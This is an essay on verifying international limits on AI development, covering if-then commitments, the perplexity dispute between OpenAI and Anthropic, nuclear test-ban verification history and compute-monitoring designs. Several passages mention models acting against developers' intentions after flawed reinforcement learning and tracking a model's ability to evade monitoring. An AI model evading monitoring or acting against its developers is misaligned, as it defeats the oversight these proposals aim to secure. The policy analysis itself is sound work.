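AI companies already make promises of this kind. Under a typical policy that Painter describes, if a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, the company must ensure that the model refuses such requests and cannot be stolen. If these protections are not ready, the company stops making its models more capable until the protections are in place. By February 2025, up to 20 companies had signed commitments, first made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to write such policies.

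The parties do not need to agree on when or whether the danger will arrive. Painter argues that people who think dangerous capabilities are far off should have no objection, because if they are right, the policy will require nothing of them. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy also considers the approach compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress. This partly solves the problem that experts disagree about the danger, although a sceptical government would still risk a false alarm.

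Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, extend the promise from one company to all the leading ones. Their scheme has five steps:

- developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities;
- if a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, restricts access to similar models and stops publishing related research;
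- other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work;
- the developer investigates the capability and adds safeguards;
- work resumes once the safeguards meet an agreed standard.

Alaga and Schuett's scheme could be voluntary, contractual or legally required, and in one version a single auditor tests every developer's models. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Agreeing on what "sufficiently" means is much harder. They call the danger threshold one of the most important and most difficult parts of their scheme, and leave it undefined. A high threshold avoids needless pauses but may let a dangerous model through. They also leave open which other models count as similar.

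Measurement is also a problem. Open Philanthropy has warned that tests of AI capabilities are not on track to play the role people expect. METR put together AI research tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and by early 2025 models did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Painter concluded that it would become harder to show a model was safe by pointing to tasks it failed. He suggested basing some triggers on how people use the models or on incident reports, but an incident report may come only after the capability has arrived.

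Who judges whether a model has reached the trigger matters more between governments than between companies. If each government judges its own models, the first to reach the trigger can deny it. If a government can declare that its rival has reached the trigger, it can do so falsely to hold the rival back. A neutral panel would need access to both countries' most secret models, which raises the same fear of exposing secrets that has prevented many arms agreements.

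METR's early proposals for company policies included an escape clause that let a developer continue if it thought the risk from AI was already intolerably high and stopping would make things worse. The developer also had to tell the authorities and call for the state to intervene. Two governments that could not check on each other might each invoke such a clause on suspicion alone.

An if-then commitment also postpones the hardest decision, because the country that reaches the trigger first must hold back just when its lead is most valuable. But by then its rival will have had time to prepare sanctions or other responses, and to go ahead the country would have to break a specific promise instead of merely declining to make one.

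### The dispute over a yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how to measure AI progress in order to limit it. On 22 November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published figures for the company's models on a measure called perplexity. He proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

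Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p* over all tokens).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

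OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and be required to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. It suggests perplexity as a measurement, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ". But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach.

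Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and released Anthropic's own figures, but found three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

One problem with a limit on loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, is that it covers only pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, a later stage in which feedback teaches the model to solve problems and write code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 is less capable.

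The history of OpenAI's models supports Kaplan on this point. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would spot this trick at once, but to catch subtler ones they might have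 to read the company's training methods and data, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. It might also be unclear what counts as cheating, for example if a company had a genuine reason to train a model to predict several tokens at a time.

Kaplan's remaining concern is that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic says it has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning exercises contributed to recent incidents. If he is right, a badly chosen limit could make AI more dangerous even if everyone complied with it.

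Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but rivals would find them harder to verify. To measure how much AI has sped up a laboratory's research, for instance, an inspector would need its internal records and an estimate of what its staff would have achieved without AI.

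Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project still favour even the simplest limit on perplexity, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think it would slow progress and create a standard that companies could add to. They also think a third party could quite easily create a shared set of texts for comparing companies, which would help with thezvi's objection that scores depend on the data and on how each model divides text into tokens.

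OpenAI and Anthropic operate under the same government, and their leaders both support pacing. The United States and China would have to agree on pacing with less goodwill and possibly little time. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In September 2026, that left about eighteen months to agree on shared safety standards, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said did not yet exist.

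### Fixing the wrong threshold

A limit that looks sensible when negotiators sign it can become useless within a few years. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report training runs using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than this, and in many cases far less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the models below the threshold included some that advanced the frontier. A treaty banning training above 10²⁶ operations would have permitted all of them.

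In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned in January 2025 that AI laws were mostly based on the assumption that larger-scale pretraining led to more capable models, just as companies were turning to other methods. Negotiators who responded by ignoring pretraining would soon have been proved wrong too, because OpenAI's figures show pretraining improving quickly again from GPT-5.3 onwards.

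Supporters of early limits reply that the parties can revise them. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice the worst gaming of the standard and amend it, and Altman and Brockman want limits that loosen as safety methods improve. Collingridge gave similar advice about technology in general, recommending options that are easy to correct, since nobody can foresee all the effects of a decision.

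A treaty between rivals is harder to correct than a company policy. By the time a threshold is out of date, both sides know who gains from keeping it, and that side can refuse to change it. The uncertainty that helped them agree is gone. Loosening a limit is also risky. Larsen and colleagues warn that if a cap applies only to finished models, companies will keep discovering better training methods without using them. When the cap rises or someone breaks it, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without it.

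Some treaties are easier to revise. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer lets its parties tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new agreement. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing countries can bind everyone. In 1990 they used this procedure to turn a planned 50 percent cut in the main chemicals into a complete phase-out. The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries vote on their most valuable technology, but they could agree to regular reviews, or let a threshold expire on a fixed date unless both renewed it. An expiry date would keep them from being stuck with a bad limit, but either side could also easily end a useful limit by declining to renew it.

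The chance that limits will be revised also affects which verification tools are worth building early. A device that only counts computing operations can check only one kind of limit, whereas re-running a sample of a laboratory's declared work could help check limits on computing power or perplexity, or whatever limits replaced them.

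## In arms control, which came first, the tools or the treaty?

Advocates of early AI verification often cite nuclear arms control as proof that tools lead to treaties. In the Center for Humane Technology podcast episode *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress says that seismic stations made it possible to ban underground nuclear tests, and that an X-ray scanner made possible the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Amodo names two examples for AI verification to follow: Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear explosions, and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites.

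The nuclear test ban is the best case to check, because governments argued about how to verify it for almost forty years. Its history only partly supports the advocates of earlier verification tools.

### The 1958 Conference of Experts

In the 1950s the nuclear powers tested their bombs mostly in the open air. Fallout from an American test in 1954 reached a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making others seriously ill, and many people began to call for an end to testing. As with the Baruch Plan, the United States wanted working controls before any agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first.

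President Eisenhower refused to hold political talks until scientists had agreed on a monitoring system. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that technical talks were a deliberate attempt to delay a ban and that experts could not solve a political problem, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. Khrushchev gave way in May 1958. The test-ban talks therefore began with the technical work, much as AI verification advocates would now recommend.

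The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The scientists quickly agreed that they could detect explosions in the air and the sea from sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris. A bomb buried deep enough releases no debris, so they could detect it only by the shaking of the ground, which earthquakes also cause. They had data from just one fully contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier. About ten earthquakes a day produce seismic waves of similar size.

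The experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moves to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. The method requires a clear reading of a very small movement at several stations.

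The number of stations needed depended on how small an explosion the system had to identify. The Americans calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 stations on land, which he thought could identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the experts estimated at 20 to 100 a year.

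The conference recommended a system based on Penney's plan but did not settle who would decide when inspectors could visit a suspicious site. The Western delegates wanted an inspection after every unidentified event, and the Soviet delegates wanted a veto.

### Earthquakes and big holes

Political negotiations opened in October 1958, and the nuclear powers stopped testing while they talked. In January 1959 the Americans announced that, based on their latest underground tests, the proposed network would reliably identify only explosions of at least about 20 kilotons, larger than the Hiroshima bomb, rather than the expected five kilotons.

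Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then presented a way to cheat. He calculated that if a country exploded its bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the seismic signal might be up to 300 times weaker. Soviet scientists asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

When the two sides' scientists met again in late 1959, they disagreed along national lines about almost everything, from the quality of an American seismograph to which data points to leave out. Barth gives the formulas that each side fitted to the same explosions, where *M* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* is the explosive yield in kilotons:

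- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a one-kiloton bomb, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. This difference matters because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. The Americans estimated that a monitoring system would have to pick out a one-kiloton test from 25,000 earthquakes a year of at least that magnitude. The Soviet delegation's final estimate was 3,000.

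The American estimates were far too pessimistic. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). Latter's theory was sound, but digging the hole was harder than it seemed. In 1962 an American project planned to dig a cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons, for $3.2 million. By 1965 the project had spent more than that and had not started on the cavity.

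Nobody could have known all this in 1959 from so little data. But a government that wants to wait for a tool has to judge what the tool can do, and in this case each government's scientists gave the answer that suited its policy.

### Project Vela and the 1963 treaty

The American government responded to the bad news by paying for research. In March 1959 an expert panel recommended that it spend about $18 million a year on improving seismology, which had been receiving about $0.7 million. In September the Defense Department gave the work, which became Project Vela, to its Advanced Research Projects Agency.

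Vela began almost four years before the first test-ban treaty, but after negotiations had started. The prospect of a treaty, along with the military's wish to know about Soviet tests, created the demand for the tools.

The programme produced useful results within three years. It set up a worldwide network of standard seismographs, which grew to about 125 stations. Researchers found that instruments in deep boreholes picked up signals five to ten times more clearly. They also found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not the 100 estimated from 1930s records.

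With fewer unexplained events, the United States could ask for fewer inspections. In 1961 it wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory. By the end of 1962 it would accept eight to ten, and in 1963 it asked for seven. Khrushchev offered two or three. In a letter dated December 1962, Kennedy (1963) told Khrushchev he was encouraged that the Soviet Union had accepted on-site inspection in principle. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, said in a joint message that the gap between three inspections and seven "should not be impossible to resolve" (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*).

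The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, inspections might also have exposed its greatly exaggerated claims about how many nuclear weapons it could deliver. Even if the two sides had agreed on a number, Richards and Zavales think a comprehensive test ban would probably have lacked the two-thirds majority it needed in the US Senate.

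On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev proposed a test ban that left out underground tests, which would avoid the question of inspections. The negotiators finished the text that month, in under two weeks. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It had no provisions for verification, and each country relied on its own instruments.

Detection tools seem to have shaped what the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty covered. It mostly banned nuclear tests that countries could detect from a distance and permitted those they could not. However, it also banned tests in space, which were still hard to detect. The United States launched the first Vela satellites, which were designed to spot them, about a week after the treaty took effect.

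The armed forces' desire to keep testing could also explain the same facts. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the country kept up an extensive programme of underground tests. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

### Better tools, but no comprehensive ban

Seismology improved, but a comprehensive ban did not follow fairly soon, so poor seismology was probably not the main obstacle.

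In the early 1960s researchers found a better way to tell explosions from earthquakes, by comparing waves that travel through the Earth's interior with waves that travel along its surface. When the interior waves are the same size, an earthquake's surface waves are more than six times as large as an explosion's. By the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, according to Richards and Zavales. They add that if the powers had built the network recommended in Geneva, it would have performed about ten times better than that standard.

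A comprehensive test ban treaty came only in 1996, more than 25 years after the tools had become good enough by the American standard of 1963. Better tools might still have helped in 1963, when Kennedy, Khrushchev and Macmillan all apparently favoured a full ban, but having them later was not enough to revive that opportunity.

Most of the improvement came from monitoring real underground explosions, which a ban in 1958 would have prevented. Governments could have used other explosions and earthquakes instead, but would have learned more slowly.

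### The threshold treaty and the Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Their negotiators drafted the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in five weeks, in time for a summit.

Verification did not determine the test limit. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that American officials considered 75 and 100 kilotons before the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored compliance with any of these limits. The highest interfered least with American weapons plans, and delaying the limit until 1976 gave both sides time to test larger warheads first.

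The two countries had agreed to exchange data on their test sites and past explosions, but only after ratification. The data would have made their estimates more accurate. The United States did not ratify the treaty, partly because its estimates of Soviet tests were uncertain, so it did not get the data. Both countries said they were observing the limit in the meantime.

Seismic estimates of an explosion's size had two sources of error. Random variation meant that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, an uncertainty factor of 2. Geology added a consistent bias. Hot rock beneath the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, so a formula based on Nevada makes explosions elsewhere look too large. It gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska. American analysts adopted only about half the correction the data suggested for Soviet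 sites, and through the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Scientists could reduce the random error by combining several kinds of seismic wave. If each of *n* independent methods has an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is

*F* = *K*^(1/√*n*).

With three methods and *K* = 2, *F* is about 1.5, which narrows the range for a 150-kiloton explosion to between 100 and 225 kilotons. The American government did not formally adopt this approach, and policymakers kept hearing that the uncertainty was a factor of 2.

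The Reagan administration preferred an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. How fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that the Soviet Union had dropped its objection that such close access would allow spying.

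In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other measure one of its explosions, in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. CORRTEX reportedly gave the Nevada test a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency said distant seismographs had given 140. The State Department insisted that the test was within the limit, and the CORRTEX reading exceeded it by less than the method's margin of error.

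Both sides nevertheless gained confidence from the exercise, according to *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* by Ifft, who was deputy head of the American team that negotiated the treaty in 1974. The treaty came into force with new verification rules in December 1990, sixteen years after the two leaders signed it. The experiment is a good precedent for rivals testing a tool together, but it helped complete an agreement that already existed.

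### Did demands for verification delay a ban?

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the main obstacle to stricter limits was the Reagan and Bush administrations' desire to keep testing, not verification. The administrations, they say, used technical doubts to put off a comprehensive ban. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it works only if the country being checked announces its test and allows a hole to be drilled beside it. It cannot detect a secret explosion, so it would have been useless for policing a complete ban.

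Their best evidence comes from Frank Gaffney, an opponent of the ban who had recently left a senior post in the Defense Department. He wrote in 1988 that some officials saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues. They reasoned that the more time negotiators wasted on irrelevant techniques, the easier it would be to resist a comprehensive ban. The administration also turned down a proposal in Congress to put 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no data from there.

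Van der Vink and Paine had a stake in the dispute, because both worked for organisations that had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union. Paine's was the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. But Gaffney's account does not depend on their judgement.

Ifft's account supports the reply that the uncertainty was real. Because the data fitted yields both above and below 150 kilotons, American scientists could not refute the accusations of cheating. Ifft argues that such accusations, if unresolved, will severely damage any treaty. To his knowledge, it is still unclear whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit. Van der Vink and Paine say that all the Soviet results were within the range expected of compliant tests.

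People can also demand verification sincerely. Eisenhower wanted a test ban but still insisted on controls, and many senators would not have voted for a treaty they thought the Soviet Union could break in secret. The charge of deliberate delay is much stronger for the 1980s than for the 1950s.

Proposing to build the tools first carries the same risk. If governments accept that an agreement must wait for good enough tools, opponents can keep saying the tools are not good enough. That would be harder if negotiators wrote down the required standard beforehand, such as the smallest violation a tool must detect and how often it must detect it.

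### The comprehensive ban of 1996

Nuclear testing had largely stopped before the comprehensive test ban treaty was ready. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in October 1990, and Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests in 1992. Formal negotiations began in January 1994, and the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996.

The treaty's monitoring system includes 170 seismic stations, the same number as in the network negotiators discussed in 1960. Other stations detect sound waves in the air and oceans or sample the air for radioactive particles. Part of the system was working by 1995, while the talks were still under way, and the system later detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

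The treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 countries on a list of those with nuclear reactors ratify it, and nine have not, including the United States and China. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Governments can still value a verification tool without accepting the agreement it was built for. The first Trump administration declined to seek ratification but continued to support the monitoring system, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*.

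Fist points out that no country has tested after signing the treaty. The risk of detection probably contributed to this success. But the main powers had stopped testing for political reasons before most of the network existed.

### Satellites, inspectors and germs

The order varied across three other treaties. SALT I, the 1972 agreement limiting American and Soviet missiles, relied on satellites that both countries had built for spying. The United States first photographed the Soviet Union from orbit in 1960, to find out how many missiles it had. The satellites let the two governments limit missile launchers without admitting inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

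The satellites came first in this case, but nobody had built them in the hope of a treaty. They also influenced what the treaty limited, because they could not count warheads.

In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors visited bases, watched the destruction of missiles and lived beside a missile factory in each country. Such inspections would have been technically possible decades earlier, but the Soviet Union had long opposed them. Mikhail Gorbachev reversed that position after he came to power in 1985.

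The X-ray scanner that Fist mentions had the narrower job of telling banned missiles from permitted ones at the Soviet factory. It went into service only in 1990, more than two years after the leaders signed the treaty. The expectation that such a device would work may still have made the deal easier.

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American intelligence had discovered the missile years earlier, but Washington could not persuade Russia to give it up.

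The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no verification system. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so it had little to lose by signing. The Soviet Union signed too, then secretly expanded its programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, but in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible.

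| Agreement | Tool-ready date | Agreement date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | Late 1950s for most tests in air and sea; from October 1963 for space | August 1963 | The main powers moved their tests underground |
| Threshold Test Ban | By 1974 for distant seismographs; 1988 for the on-site method | July 1974; in force December 1990 | Both sides said they complied, but the US alleged violations |
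| Comprehensive Test Ban | Late 1960s, by the US standard of 1963 | September 1996 | Not in force, but no signatory is known to have tested since |
| SALT I | 1960s | May 1972 | Limited launchers but not warheads |
| INF Treaty | Inspections possible for decades; X-ray scanner in 1990 | December 1987 | Eliminated 2,692 missiles; the US left in 2019 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | April 1972 | The Soviet Union violated it in secret |

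Tools affected the scope of at least two of these agreements, the 1963 test ban and SALT I. They were not always necessary, since governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention without any, but that treaty also shows the danger of doing so. The long wait for a comprehensive test ban shows that tools were not sufficient either. Six treaties are too few to measure how much an early tool raises the chance of agreement. The sample also leaves out negotiations that governments never attempted because they saw no way to check compliance.

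Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds a different pattern, in which verification improves in stages. All the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. Inspectors working under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at first concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments gave the inspectors much stronger powers. According to Baker, the strongest systems have had no known major failures. By this account, even a weak early tool could be useful, as long as governments can improve it before a failure becomes disastrous.

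### Where AI differs

AI is advancing much faster than nuclear weapons did. Seismologists needed about a decade after the Geneva conference to reach the standard the United States wanted. A one-kiloton bomb shook the ground as much in 1968 as in 1958, so every improvement in their instruments brought them closer to that standard. If the computing power used to train leading AI models kept growing at its recent rate, it would increase about a millionfold in a decade, while the amount needed for a violation would fall each year. An AI verification tool could therefore improve every year and still fall behind.

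Slow diplomacy would also do more harm with AI than it did with nuclear testing. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty waited sixteen years for ratification, but the delay did limited harm because both sides said they were observing it. If a treaty on automated AI research took that long, the research would probably be automated long before the treaty was ratified.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check, and that no comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful behaviour in advance. This is a serious problem for any rule about what a model can or will do, but a less serious one for rules about computing power, since chips and electricity can be measured.

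Ownership may matter as much as speed. Governments owned the bombs and the test sites, so Reagan and Gorbachev could decide themselves to let foreign scientists in. Private companies own most of the data centres used for advanced AI, though there are few of these companies. Fist says that Nvidia designs about 90 percent of the world's AI chips and that large American cloud companies use around 70 percent of those. A few firms could therefore add a new tool to much of the world's supply of AI chips, but they could also lobby effectively against it. China is also trying to end its dependence on them.

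Inspecting private industry has precedents. Baker notes that international inspectors already check civilian nuclear plants, and estimates that inspecting data centres might cost no more. But he warned in 2023 that governments would accept less expense and inconvenience for AI because they gave its dangers a lower priority. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 may be a closer precedent for the United States and China, since it has both countries admit international inspectors to commercial chemical plants. But most of those plants make ordinary products by well-known methods, whereas a leading AI company's training methods are among its most valuable secrets.

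## How would the tools work, and how ready are they?

A verifier has to check the computing that a rival declares and rule out any large undeclared amount. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a classification of verification methods, describes agreements built around a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. The verifier has to account for everything above the threshold, so a lower threshold means it has to find smaller collections of chips.

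Most current engineering work deals with declared computing. Governments would depend heavily on intelligence agencies to find undeclared computing. The Institute for Progress recommends that American agencies use satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, informants and intelligence on the chip supply chain to look for foreign data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that energy monitoring can reveal large clusters of AI chips. Small or scattered collections would be harder to spot.

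### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers. They think that any one layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, and that several together would cover each other's weak points.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | AI chips keep protected records of their own activity | The chip's supplier may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing | Some versions in common use, but with severe security problems |
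| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips | Needs research, design and manufacture |
| Analog sensors | Instruments measure physical signals such as power use, and secure computers check that the declared work accounts for them | Needs sensors in every data centre and separate trusted computers | Needs research, design and manufacture |
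| Whistleblower programmes | Staff have a safe way to report violations and a reason to do so | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty | Ready to start |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully | Relatively simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings | Already in use |

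Baker and colleagues expected that a state could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers had made substantial progress on them.

They call the six layers largely independent, and the share of violations that the layers miss together depends heavily on whether that is true. If three layers each miss 20 percent of violations independently, all three together miss only 0.8 percent. But if a single fault disables all three in 10 percent of cases, they miss at least 10 percent of violations, however good each layer is otherwise. Such shared faults are plausible, because taps and sensors both need secure computers to analyse their data, and whistleblowing and interviews both depend on finding staff who know about the violation.

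### One system from start to finish

Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) describes how taps and secure computers could work together. Cankaya published it as a working draft to attract criticism. The system is designed for existing data centres and mostly uses parts already on sale, since new AI chips take years to arrive. Cankaya thinks that governments and companies will accept it only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1 percent.

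Suppose someone sends a question to an AI model in a monitored data centre. The question and the model's answer travel along an optical cable that connects a group of AI chips to the outside world. A splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, sends a copy of the light to a network tap. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps to keep records or carry out legal surveillance.

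The tap computes a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, for each small batch of traffic, without interpreting the data. Changing a single letter of the data would produce a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, so it learns nothing about the question or the answer. The hashes also serve as what cryptographers call a commitment, since the prover can no longer replace the data with something more innocent without causing a mismatch.

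The prover might worry that the verifier's tap is secretly sending out more than hashes, so the prover receives a copy of the tap's output and computes the same hashes itself. A malicious tap could still hide a message in the timing of its signals, so the prover's equipment receives each signal and resends it at a different time. The verifier gets a copy of the resent signals to confirm that the prover has not altered their contents.

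The prover stores the original data and writes a manifest listing what each range of hashes represents, such as an answer to a question or a file download. Nothing more happens to most of the records.

Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the prover to produce the data behind them. The challenge arrives over a link that physically carries signals in only one direction, so no data can leak back along it.

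The data then goes into an auditing environment, a sealed set of computers inside the prover's data centre, possibly as small as three server racks. It contains at least three separate clusters, and the prover, the verifier and a third party each trust a different one. Each cluster receives the same data, checks that it matches the hash, and reruns the question through the declared model to see whether it gives the same answer.

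Re-running a large model takes powerful chips, and perhaps neither side has any that it fully trusts. Cankaya proposes running the calculation on an untrusted chip that has no access to the answer the prover reported, so the chip can match that answer only by doing the work. A much simpler trusted computer then compares the two answers.

The clusters also check whether the work followed the agreement. They might check whether the model was on an approved list, whether the chips were training a model or only running a finished one (inference), or whether someone used the model for a forbidden purpose. Software can check a model against a list, but judging what it was used for might require another AI model to read the records.

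A result leaves the auditing environment only if the clusters agree on it, and both sides see it. If everything is in order, the output might be only a list of the hashes that passed. If not, it could identify the suspicious hashes.

This arrangement doesn't require a chip that both countries trust, which Cankaya considers close to impossible to build. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, both sides have to inspect only the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures, none of which contain computing parts. Guards, cameras and surprise inspections have to protect everything else from tampering.

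*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a more detailed design for the tap. It estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Getting the same answer twice

The system depends on a computer giving the same answer when it repeats a calculation, and AI chips do not always do this. Computers round numbers at each step, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. An AI model performs billions of additions for each word, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it is handling at once. A tiny rounding difference can occasionally change a word in the model's answer.

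Cankaya says the auditors can reproduce an answer exactly, even on different hardware, if the prover records these conditions, and has demonstrated this on a small open model. A commenter on the draft objected that a single unpredictable component anywhere in a company's software would break the method, and that any update might break it again. Cankaya pointed out that several widely used programs for running models already give repeatable results, and the commenter accepted this for inference but not for training.

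Training is harder to verify than inference because each step starts from the result of the previous one, so it is difficult to check a few steps in isolation. Cankaya suggests verifying inference first and examining finished models until training checks are ready. That would still be useful for a limit on automated AI research, since AI systems run inference when they do research. But it would leave a gap in verifying the training of their successors, which many proposed limits are meant to control.

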